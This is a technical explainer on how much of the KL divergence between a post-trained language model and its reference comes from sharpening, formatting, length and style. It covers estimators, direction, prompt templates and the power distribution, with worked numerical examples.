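# How much of the KL divergence after post-training is sharpening, formatting and style

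## What KL from a reference model measures and why its size is ambiguous

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. People who train language models use it to measure how much a stage of training changed a model, by comparing the model before and after that stage. A larger KL means the model changed more, but not necessarily that it learned more, because learning to solve harder problems and picking up the habit of starting every reply with "Certainly" both count towards the same total.

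### Base models, post-training and the reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get a reply, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole reply. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over strings. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) starts from this definition.

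Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, so if a user types a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the saved copies of the model (checkpoints) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. The middle stage deliberately includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so even this base model has already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's responses.

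Post-training turns a base model into one people can use, usually by combining up to three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict example responses to prompts. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Post-training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models for SFT, about 200,000 preference pairs, and about 105,000 prompts for RLVR (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse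 in post-training?*).

Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. It also lists an Olmo 3 variant called RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four stages of reinforcement learning, with general chat and style left until the last stage.

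A single training stage can change both form and content, so we can't separate the two in a KL figure just by knowing which stage produced it. SFT for ZAYA1-8B established the chat template, the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation, but also trained the model on 660 billion tokens that included mathematics, code and long reasoning, so any KL from that stage includes both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, offers a rough division that is fine as a first orientation: pretraining gives knowledge, SFT gives form, preference tuning gives taste and reinforcement learning gives judgment. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a related but stronger claim.

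The reference model is the model as it stood before the stage under study. Often that is the base model, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, began its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Its KL from the base model covers everything since pretraining. Its KL from that SFT checkpoint leaves out the first round of SFT and includes the loss of the long reasoning traces, and its KL from its own DPO checkpoint covers only RLVR. All three are legitimate figures for the same finished model, but a chat format learned in SFT and unchanged by RLVR would add to the KL from the base model and not to the KL from the DPO checkpoint.

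### The definitions

Write *p* for the trained model, *q* for the reference, *x* for a prompt and *y* for a whole response. The KL of the trained model from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

To measure KL, one samples responses from the trained model, computes how many times more probable each is under the trained model than under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. With several prompts, one averages over those too. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, so a response that training made 1,000 times more probable contributes ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. A single response can contribute a negative amount, but the full average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. People call KL a distance, but Lambert points out that this is loose usage. For one thing, swapping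 the two distributions generally gives a different number. Unless stated otherwise, KL here means KL(trained‖reference).

Entropy is the companion quantity, and it describes one distribution instead of comparing two:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

It measures how spread out the distribution is. A model that chooses evenly among ten openings has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over its openings. A model that always uses the same one has an entropy of zero. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL brings entropy into it:

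$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x)\;-\;H(p)$$

The first term is large when the trained model produces outputs that were improbable under the reference. Because of the second term, any loss of entropy raises KL by the same amount if the first term stays fixed. Suppose the reference chose evenly among those ten openings and the trained model always uses one of them. The first term stays at 2.3 nats because every opening was equally probable under the reference. Entropy falls from 2.3 nats to zero, so KL is 2.3 nats, even though the reference already produced that opening one time in ten.

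### How the tokens add up

A response is a sequence of tokens, and the chain rule of probability turns its probability into a product, one factor for each token given everything before it. Logarithms turn products into sums. The log-ratio for a whole response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

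Here *t* counts positions, the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before position *t*, and the end marker counts as a token. Now average both sides over responses from the trained model. At each position, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one. That inner average is exactly the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position, the token-level KL. What remains is

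$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

So sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the token-level values. This is why one can ask which parts of a response the KL comes from at all: the terms are never negative, and they add up to the whole. (It is also why longer responses tend to have more KL.)

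Both models in the formula receive the same earlier tokens, which come from the trained model. If the trained model opens with an unusual word, that choice adds to the sum once, at the position where the word occurs. After that, both models have the word in their context, so every later term is zero if the reference would continue from it just as the trained model does.

### A greeting against an answer

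Take a question with a short answer, and let the response consist of an opening word and then the answer. The reference gave the opening word a probability of 1/1000. The trained model always uses it. The token-level KL at the first position is

$$1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.001}=6.9\text{ nats}$$

Suppose also that the reference answered correctly 10% of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time. Counting only whether the answer is right or wrong, that change costs

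$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1.76\text{ nats}$$

If the reference would also have been right 10% of the time after that opening word, the two divergences add by the chain rule to about 8.7 nats. The greeting accounts for four fifths of that total, and the useful change, from a model that is nearly always wrong to one that is nearly always right, accounts for the rest.

Making the trained model perfect would not change the comparison much, since going from 10% to 100% adds only 2.3 nats. In general, an outcome that becomes certain adds the logarithm of one over its old probability, so a right answer adds more than this greeting only if the reference gave it less than one chance in a thousand. The KL does not depend on what the tokens mean, so relabeling the whole vocabulary in the same way for both models would leave it unchanged.

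The numbers are invented, but something like this happens in real models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced Gemma4-31B to begin its answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with its most probable first token, then its second most probable, and so on, and let it finish each answer. The base model spread its probability fairly widely over first tokens, and its ranking was somewhat informative, with accuracy falling from 70.0% for the top-ranked token to 55.3% for the twentieth. After instruction tuning, the model put nearly all its probability on very few first tokens, and a token's rank no longer predicted correctness. The model had gained a strong new preference among first tokens, with no sign that the preferred ones helped, but the comparison spans all of post-training and so does not show which stage was responsible.

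Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with factual questions in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. Their pretrained models gave a lot of probability to filler such as "the" as the first word of an answer, while the fine-tuned models moved probability to more relevant words. They expected this shift to obscure the differences they cared about, so they kept only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, and computed KL on the result. This is reasonable, but it measures a different quantity. If the fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on those ten tokens and the reference model gave them a total of 1%, rescaling lowers the KL by about 4.6 nats, and some of that reduction may reflect more than filler.

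### What the size does tell

Published KL values differ by several orders of magnitude. At the low end, KL is a good sign of whether training is having any effect. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL from the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful reinforcement-learning run on GSM8K, but reached only 0.003 in a run on harder problems, where the model stayed close to its starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports much larger values, from 0.4 to 1,254.7, for two small instruction-tuned models after various kinds of further training.

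A large KL is harder to interpret, because changes that involve no learning can produce one just as large. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated KL from the probabilities that many models gave to the same 10,000 texts. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text between fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.44 between models and copies with weights rounded to 8 bits, which saves memory but teaches the model nothing. The two medians come from different sets of models, and the texts were not the models' own responses, so the similarity may not hold in general.

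The best evidence that the size of the KL matters comes from forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained models on a new task and found that KL on that task predicted how much performance they lost on old ones. A curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a toy setting and 71% in language models. The toy setting also shows that KL is only loosely related to success on the new task. A small network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture. Suppose a reference gives all ten digits equal probability. For an even picture, a trained network that spreads its answers equally over the five even digits has a KL of 0.7 nats from the reference, while one that always answers "4" has a KL of 2.3 nats, although both are always correct.

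*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker correlation with forgetting, 0.52, and in some cases the training run with the higher KL caused less forgetting. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6% on other tasks at a KL of 39.3 after training on its own correct answers, but only 28.9% at a KL of 48.4 after ordinary SFT. KL probably still tracks some of the side effects of training, which is different from measuring what the model learned.

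### Where the KL can come from

Sharpening moves probability towards responses the reference already favoured and keeps their ranking; its exact form is the power distribution. Mode collapse is settling on one or a few of many acceptable responses, whether or not the reference favoured them. Length adds KL because a longer response has more positions where the models can differ. Formatting covers headings, lists, answer boxes and where a response stops. Persona markers are the trained assistant's mannerisms, such as a fixed greeting or disclaimer. New content means answers, facts, strategies or behaviours to which the reference gave almost no probability. People usually mean this when they say training taught a model something.

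These sources overlap. If the reference model already favoured one greeting and training made it use that greeting every time, the change is both sharpening and a persona marker. A mannerism can also affect what the model writes next. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that "Okay" opens 82.5% of 148,607 reasoning traces, and examined how such opening words come to act as cues. Olmo 3's most probable continuation was "Okay, so I'm not sure" after pretraining alone, and "Okay, let's see" after further training on a midtraining data mix. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the choice of first token continues to affect predictions later in the response, mostly at a small fraction of positions. An opening word can therefore be only a habit in one model but affect the rest of the response in another, and its token-level KL may be the same in both.

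For this reason the shares need not add up neatly to 100%, and no single calculation will produce them. Someone with a KL figure in hand can still get a long way by working through it in order:

1. Settle what the figure refers to: which model comes first, how long the responses are, and what prompt format both models received.
2. Build a sharpened version of the reference and see how much of the KL it accounts for.
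3. Group the responses that amount to the same answer, and check how much of the KL is a choice within groups.
4. Find the tokens that carry the KL.
5. Separate form from content and measure what is left.
6. Swap tokens between the two models while they generate, to see which differences affect the result.
7. Ask whether the reference could already produce the behaviour, for instance in one of many sampled attempts, before accepting that training taught it.

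## Measuring KL: direction, length and prompt format

Direction, response length, prompt format and estimation method can each change the measured KL between the same two models severalfold.

### Direction

KL(trained‖reference) is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference's. KL(reference‖trained) inverts the ratio and averages over the reference's outputs. The table gives both, in nats, for two small changes. In the first, training raises one of two equally likely options to 99%. In the second, it raises an option from 0.1% to 50%. The last column is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative explained below.

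| Probability of one option | KL(trained‖reference) | KL(reference‖trained) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% → 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

In the first row, training cuts one option's probability from 50% to 1%. KL(reference‖trained) weights that option's log-ratio by one half, so the option contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96 nats, and the other option subtracts 0.34. KL(trained‖reference) weights the same drop by only 1%. If further training raised the more likely option to 99.99%, KL(reference‖trained) would rise to 3.91 nats, while KL(trained‖reference) would level off at about 0.69, because that option's probability can at most double. In the second row, the large log-ratio belongs to an option that the trained model uses half the time and the reference almost never used, so KL(trained‖reference) is larger.

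KL(trained‖reference) is therefore sensitive to new modes, meaning outputs the reference rarely produced, and KL(reference‖trained) to lost ones. Someone who claims that training added something needs the former, and someone who claims that it reduced diversity should at least look at the latter. (A new greeting counts as a new mode too.)

In *Regularization*, Lambert calls KL(trained‖reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference‖trained) the forward KL. These labels are easy to mix up because they depend on which distribution counts as the target. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives a safer rule, which is to put the model that generated the samples first.

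The forgetting results of Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(reference‖trained), which suits a measure of what a model lost. Reinforcement-learning logs usually record KL(trained‖reference), so using a logged value to read forgetting off their curve would be a mistake. In their digit task, a classifier that never gives an odd answer for an even picture has a KL(trained‖reference) of 0.7 or 2.3 nats in the examples given earlier, but its KL(reference‖trained) is infinite because the reference did give odd answers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports both directions, with KL(base‖trained) measured on the base model's completions and KL(trained‖base) on the trained model's completions. Reporting both is worth the small extra effort when both models are available.

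Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the choice. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, and take

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The average *m* gives every token at least half the probability that either model gives it. No log-ratio against *m* can therefore exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so JS can't either. JS stays finite even when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other uses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *OPDArena*, a comparison of post-training methods, that the square root of JS also obeys the triangle inequality. The square root therefore behaves like a distance, unlike KL.

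The drawback is that JS barely reflects how improbable something used to be. The greeting that went from one chance in a thousand to certainty has a KL(trained‖reference) of 6.9 nats and a JS of 0.689. Had it started at one chance in a million, KL would double to 13.8, but JS would rise only to 0.693. The cap keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average, which is one reason *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses JS. But anyone looking for new content wants to know whether the reference probability was a thousandth or a millionth, and JS is nearly the same in both cases. JS values for single tokens also do not add up to the JS of a whole response, which has the same cap of 0.69 whatever its length.

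### Length and the end of the response

Sequence-level KL is a sum over positions, so at 0.05 nats per token, a 300-token response gives 15 nats and a 600-token response gives 30. If training doubles the length of the answers, the KL can double even if the KL per token stays the same.

Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.05 nats per token in both cases, which hides the doubling. It also dilutes rare, large shifts. A response with 297 unchanged tokens and three tokens at 5 nats each has the same average as one with every token at 0.05 nats, though the two need different explanations. The first tokens tend to have the highest KL, as *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found for a DPO model, so the average falls as responses get longer. If the first token has a KL of 6.9 nats and the rest have 0.05 each, the average is 0.073 over 300 tokens and 0.061 over 600.

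There are also two ways to average the per-token KL. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.10 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.02. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.028. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives 0.06. Both are reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can misjudge the KL by a factor of two.

A change in length also has a KL of its own, which falls on the end-of-response token. Say the reference would have stopped after token 300 with probability 0.9, and the trained model always carries on. Carrying on costs ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, once. If the next 300 tokens cost 0.05 each, they add another 15. Most of the KL of a longer answer can thus come from the wording of the extra text, and rather little from the decision to write it. The reverse case is lopsided. A model that learns to stop early pays for the stop and then has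 no further positions at which to differ, so training for brevity may look like a smaller change than training for verbosity. (Sharpening over whole responses also favours short ones, so length can change without anyone having trained for it.)

Amini and colleagues treat the end marker, once drawn, as repeating forever with probability 1, so positions after it add exactly zero to the KL, while the end marker itself still counts. Scripts often mistakenly mask out the end marker along with the padding after it, which removes the stopping decision from the total. A generation limit can have a similar effect, because a response that hits the limit never reaches its ending. These omissions may matter, because *Sparse but Critical* found that JS divergence between a base model and its RLVR version was highest at the start of responses, fell through the middle and rose modestly again near the end,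 which fits changes in answer formatting and stopping.

To compare two runs at matched length, one can sum the KL over only the first *N* tokens, counting zero for any position after a response has ended. This is a true KL between distributions over the first *N* tokens, and it can't exceed the full KL. Plotting it against *N* is better still, because the curve shows whether the KL rises steadily or jumps at the start and then goes flat. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) suggests another method, developed for training because DPO sums log-ratios over each response, which favours length. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as there are in the shorter one. This keeps the whole response's mix of positions, while the first *N* tokens over-represent the opening. For a question about extra length,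 the curve over *N* is probably more useful, because it shows where the two runs start to differ.

### Prompt format

A base model's training data may not include the special markers of a chat template. If the model is scored on prompts in that template, part of the KL is an artefact of the unfamiliar markers and would shrink if the same question were given as plain text.

Xu and colleagues gave Qwen base models the same maths problems with and without the Qwen chat template. On Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 47.1% correctly from plain text and 4.6% inside the template. Its average response across five maths benchmarks grew from about 3,160 tokens in plain text to about 22,440 inside the template. The study measured accuracy and length rather than KL, but the weights were identical in both conditions, so the template alone produced a very different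 distribution over responses. Training that only taught this model to handle the template's markers would therefore register as a large change.

The drop was smaller for larger models. Qwen3-8B fell from 75.8% to 67.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 67.3% to 57.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's responses also got shorter on average, so length doesn't shift in a consistent direction that could be corrected for. Plain text isn't always the fair choice either. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) tested three formats on Qwen2.5-7B and its maths-trained counterpart, and got the best overall accuracy on a multilingual version of Math500 with the instruct template. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for the 7B model, but the two evaluations differ in language and probably in other details of the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Llama and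 DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer questions at all when given a suitable template. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3-8B base model already handled its own chat template, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the chat template only after its output layer was also trained. No single format is right for all base models, so each one needs to be checked.

This check takes little compute. One can score the responses that the trained model wrote inside its template under the reference twice, once after the template and once after the plain question. Both results are valid KLs between two distributions over responses to the same question. If the KL is 40 nats with the template and 25 nats with the plain question, then 15 of the 40 nats come from the markers' effect on the reference. If several plain formats are available, one can choose the format with the lowest KL on a separate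 set of prompts and report its KL next to the template's. It also helps to sample some answers from the reference in each format to see whether they stop, since a jump in length like the one from 3,160 to 22,440 tokens is easy to spot.

Chat models usually end a turn with a special marker, whereas a base model ends a document with a different one. If the reference gives the chat marker a one-in-a-million chance, the marker adds 13.8 nats of KL to every response, even if both models would stop at the same point. Summing the probabilities of all the end markers under each model avoids this. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which compares one model's predictions for the same text in different conversational roles, drops all control tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities before computing KL. This keeps the template from affecting the result, but applied to two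 models it would also remove any real difference in when they stop.

Sometimes the prompt format changes only the size of a result. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of answers, first with plain prompts and then with the same prompts inside the chat template. The tuned models agreed better at every size in both formats, but the average margin for the 3B and 7B tuned models was much larger inside the template. Changing the format may therefore change how many nats separate two models without changing which one is closer.

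### Whose text, which prompts, which reference

KL(trained‖reference) is defined over responses that the trained model wrote. If the reference wrote them, the average log-ratio instead estimates −KL(reference‖trained), and if another source wrote them, it can be positive or negative. Estimators that are never negative hide this error. The documentation for one of them, PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, warns that on tokens the trained model didn't generate, the result is still a divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

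During reinforcement learning, the samples often come from a slightly older copy of the model. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that such weights have high variance for long responses. For a finished model, it is simpler to draw fresh samples. The scores should use the same settings as the sampling, or the report should mention the mismatch, because text drawn at temperature 0.7, which favours probable tokens, does not come from the distribution at temperature 1.

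Xu and colleagues scored every method on the same fixed contexts, so differences in length didn't affect the results. They picked 16 prompts from each of twelve benchmarks, let the base model and an RLVR checkpoint continue each prompt for up to 128 tokens, and compared next-token distributions over the full vocabulary at up to 16 positions per continuation. But this leaves out everything after the first 128 tokens, which is nearly all the output of a model that reasons over thousands of tokens, and none of the contexts come from the SFT model being compared.

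Their results also show how much the prompts matter. For Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR on maths, the average JS divergence from the base model was 0.041 nats on maths prompts and 0.0034 on seven other kinds of task, a twelvefold difference. After SFT on the same problems, it was 0.077 and 0.026. The divergence after RLVR was therefore about half that after SFT on maths prompts, and about an eighth on the other tasks.

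The measured KL depends on which checkpoint is the reference, as the Olmo 3 example showed, and in some runs the reference itself changes during training. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compare the model during training with a running average of its own recent weights. This improved their results, but a KL logged this way reflects recent movement and can be small at the end even if the model is far from its starting point. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have no KL penalty against a reference and instead limit drift from the copy of the model that generated the samples. Those runs may not log KL from a fixed starting point, in which case researchers have to compute it afterwards from the starting and final checkpoints.

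Small KL values also need a baseline, because rounding errors alone can produce a nonzero KL between two runs of the same model. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) measures this effect in 16-bit arithmetic. It computes full-vocabulary KL at each step between runs that differ only in whether the software reuses stored intermediate results. Anyone reporting a KL of 0.003 should run the same test on the reference model, and should score both models with the same software.

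### When only the top tokens are available

Storing a probability for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more takes a lot of memory, and commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) approximates the KL at each position from the 20 most probable tokens. This approximation is good enough to find places where two models disagree, for example on whether to put single or double dollar signs around formulas.

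Twenty tokens may be enough for JS. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they carried over 90% of the JS in the high-divergence examples it inspected, which compared one model under two prompts. KL is more sensitive to the missing tokens. Suppose the listed tokens hold 90% of the trained model's probability and 99% of the reference's, with the same relative probabilities in both. The listed part of the sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99), or −0.09 nats. The missing part adds at least 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or 0.23 nats, so the true KL is at least 0.14 nats, but the truncated KL is negative. The problem is worse when a token at the top of the trained model's list is absent from the reference's list, because the log-ratio is then unknown for the sort of token that would indicate something new. A floor value can be used for the missing probability, but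 the size of the KL then depends on the floor chosen.

### Estimating the sum

Summing KL over every possible response is infeasible, so every sequence-level figure is an estimate. The simplest estimator is the log-ratio of a single sampled response, which Schulman (2020) calls k1 in *Approximating KL Divergence*. It is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true KL, but single values vary a lot and can be negative.

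Schulman describes two alternatives. Write *r* for the reference's probability of the sample divided by the trained model's. Then

$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\ln r$$

The extra term in k3 averages to zero, so k3 is also unbiased, and it is never negative. Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, while that of k3 was only 1.4 times. When the true KL was 0.5, k3 had only a small advantage, at 1.7 times compared with 2 for k1. The bias of k2 was 0.2% of the true KL in the first case and 25% in the second.

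Kishino and colleagues, who put fine-tuning at a median of 0.40 bits per byte, estimate KL as half the variance of the log-ratio across their 10,000 texts, a method closely related to k2. For a text of average length (972 bytes), 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats, far outside the range where one would expect such an approximation to be accurate. Their values are good for comparing models measured in the same way, but much less suitable for comparison with a KL computed from a model's own responses.

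For language models, k3 can be worse than k1. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original model. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats, while k3 applied to whole responses gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The larger spread came from rare samples for which the ratio *r* is enormous, typically negative reviews that were likely before training and very unlikely after it. Amini and colleagues attributed k3's low average to numerical instability in computing *r*.

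In the first example in this section, a 50/50 choice becomes 99/1 and the true KL is 0.64 nats. k3 gives 0.19 for 99 samples out of 100 and 45 for the other one, and the average is correct only because of that rare sample. If the trained model always makes the same choice, the rare sample never occurs, and k3 stays at 0.19 while the true KL is 0.69. For the greeting with a reference probability of 1/1000, k3 gives 5.9 instead of 6.9. So when a model becomes completely predictable, k3 can understate the resulting KL by up to 1 nat at each position. Many reinforcement-learning programs log k3, so their KL curves may be too low for this reason.

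A better method is to calculate the KL exactly at each position of a sampled response, using the probabilities both models already compute for every token in the vocabulary, and add up the values. The only remaining randomness is in which responses the model samples. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, is never negative and has a variance no higher than that of k1. In their test, it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. The reduction is useful but limited, because responses still differ from each other and averaging out those differences takes more prompts and samples.

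When full vocabularies take too much memory, Zhang and Ba's estimator computes the KL exactly over the top *k* tokens, then draws one token from the rest and weights it to represent all of them. Unlike plain truncation, this gives the right answer on average for any *k*. It needs the reference model's actual probability for each of those tokens, so two top-20 lists are not enough.

How a program estimates KL also affects training, even when the logged value is accurate. Shah and colleagues show that if k1 is put directly into the loss, the penalty does not, on average, pull the model towards the reference, although the logged k1 is still a good estimate of the KL. A report of training "with a KL penalty" is therefore not evidence that the KL stayed small.

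### What a report of KL must state

- The direction, which model wrote the scored text, and at what sampling settings.
- The reference checkpoint, and whether it stayed fixed during training.
- The prompts, and the exact format that each model received.
- The total per response in nats, the mean response length, and how any per-token average weights long responses.
- Whether the end marker counts, and how many responses hit the length limit.
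- The estimator, any truncation to top tokens, the number of prompts and samples, and the standard error.
- For a very small KL, the value that the same procedure gives for the reference against itself.

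## Estimating the share due to sharpening

Part of a KL figure may come from the trained model giving more probability to outputs that were already the most likely under the reference model. To estimate that part, one can sharpen a copy of the reference, tune the strength of the sharpening to bring the copy as close as possible to the trained model, and measure the KL that remains between them.

### The power distribution

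*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses it is more certain of. Certainty is measured by a "self-reward", a score that comes from the model itself. The simplest is the log-probability of the whole response. Sharpening with this score can raise accuracy because correct answers are often more probable, as they were for Phi-3.5-Mini on maths problems.

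Their definition also allows other scores, such as the model's own rating of a response when prompted to judge it. Training a model to give responses that it rarely produces but rates highly then also counts as sharpening, even though it changes which responses are most probable. Here, "sharpening" has the narrower meaning, in which the reference model's ranking of responses by probability stays the same. A claim that a training method "only sharpens" may use either meaning.

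With log-probability as the self-reward, the exact form of sharpening follows from a common training objective. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL from the reference *q*. The best distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The reward is ln *q*(*y*), so the multiplier is *q*(*y*) to the power 1/β, and the result is

$$q_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{Z_\alpha(x)},\qquad Z_\alpha(x)=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac1\beta$$

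This is the power distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the formula for α. A penalty of β = 1 corresponds to α = 2, and a weaker penalty of β = 0.5 corresponds to α = 3. At α = 2, a response that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. As α grows, the probability of the reference's most probable response approaches 1.

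A second reason to use the power distribution as the yardstick is that it lowers entropy by a given amount with the smallest possible KL from the original. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that this holds when the original has a single most likely outcome and gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

### Single tokens and whole responses

Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α raises every next-token distribution to the power α. This is similar to sampling from the power distribution but gives a different result. As Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power-SMC*, temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at each token, whereas the power distribution rescales only once, over complete responses.

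Suppose a reference model starts with "Yes" 10% of the time and always finishes that response the same way. It starts with "Well" the other 90% of the time and picks evenly among 900 continuations, so each complete "Well" response has a probability of 0.1%. At temperature 1/2, the two openings have weights 0.1² and 0.9², and the probability of "Yes" falls to 1.2%. Under the power distribution with α = 2, the single "Yes" response has weight 0.1² = 0.01, while the 900 "Well" responses have weight 0.001² each, or 0.0009 in total, so the probability of "Yes" rises to 92%.

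Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution to improve reasoning without training. They note that it differs from temperature sampling in the order of two operations. The power distribution raises the probability of each continuation of a token to a power and then adds up the results, while temperature sampling adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to a power. Temperature sampling therefore treats a token the same whether its total comes from one likely continuation or from hundreds of unlikely ones. Tomihari and Sato show that the gap between the two methods depends only on how spread out the continuations are, as measured by Rényi entropy. In the example, the odds of "Yes" against "Well" are exactly 900 times higher under the power distribution than under temperature sampling. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with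 Sampling*, prove that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for responses of two tokens.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce the entropy of whole responses. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which the entropy rises over part of the temperature range as the temperature falls, because the first token that becomes more likely is followed by a less predictable second token. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls token-by-token temperature scaling myopic for a similar reason.

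So there are two hypotheses to test, and a model can satisfy only one of them. The token-level hypothesis is much easier to test because we can get every next-token probability it requires directly from the two models.

### The KL of pure sharpening, and its ceiling

The log-ratio between the power distribution and the reference is (α − 1) ln *q* − ln *Z*. Averaging it over the power distribution gives the KL that pure sharpening would produce:

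$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\alpha\,\|\,q)=(\alpha-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\alpha}[\ln q]-\ln Z_\alpha$$

If a reference model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sharpening with α = 2 squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides by their sum, 0.46, to get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The KL is 0.091 nats. As α grows, the KL rises towards a limit of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, where the first option has all the probability.

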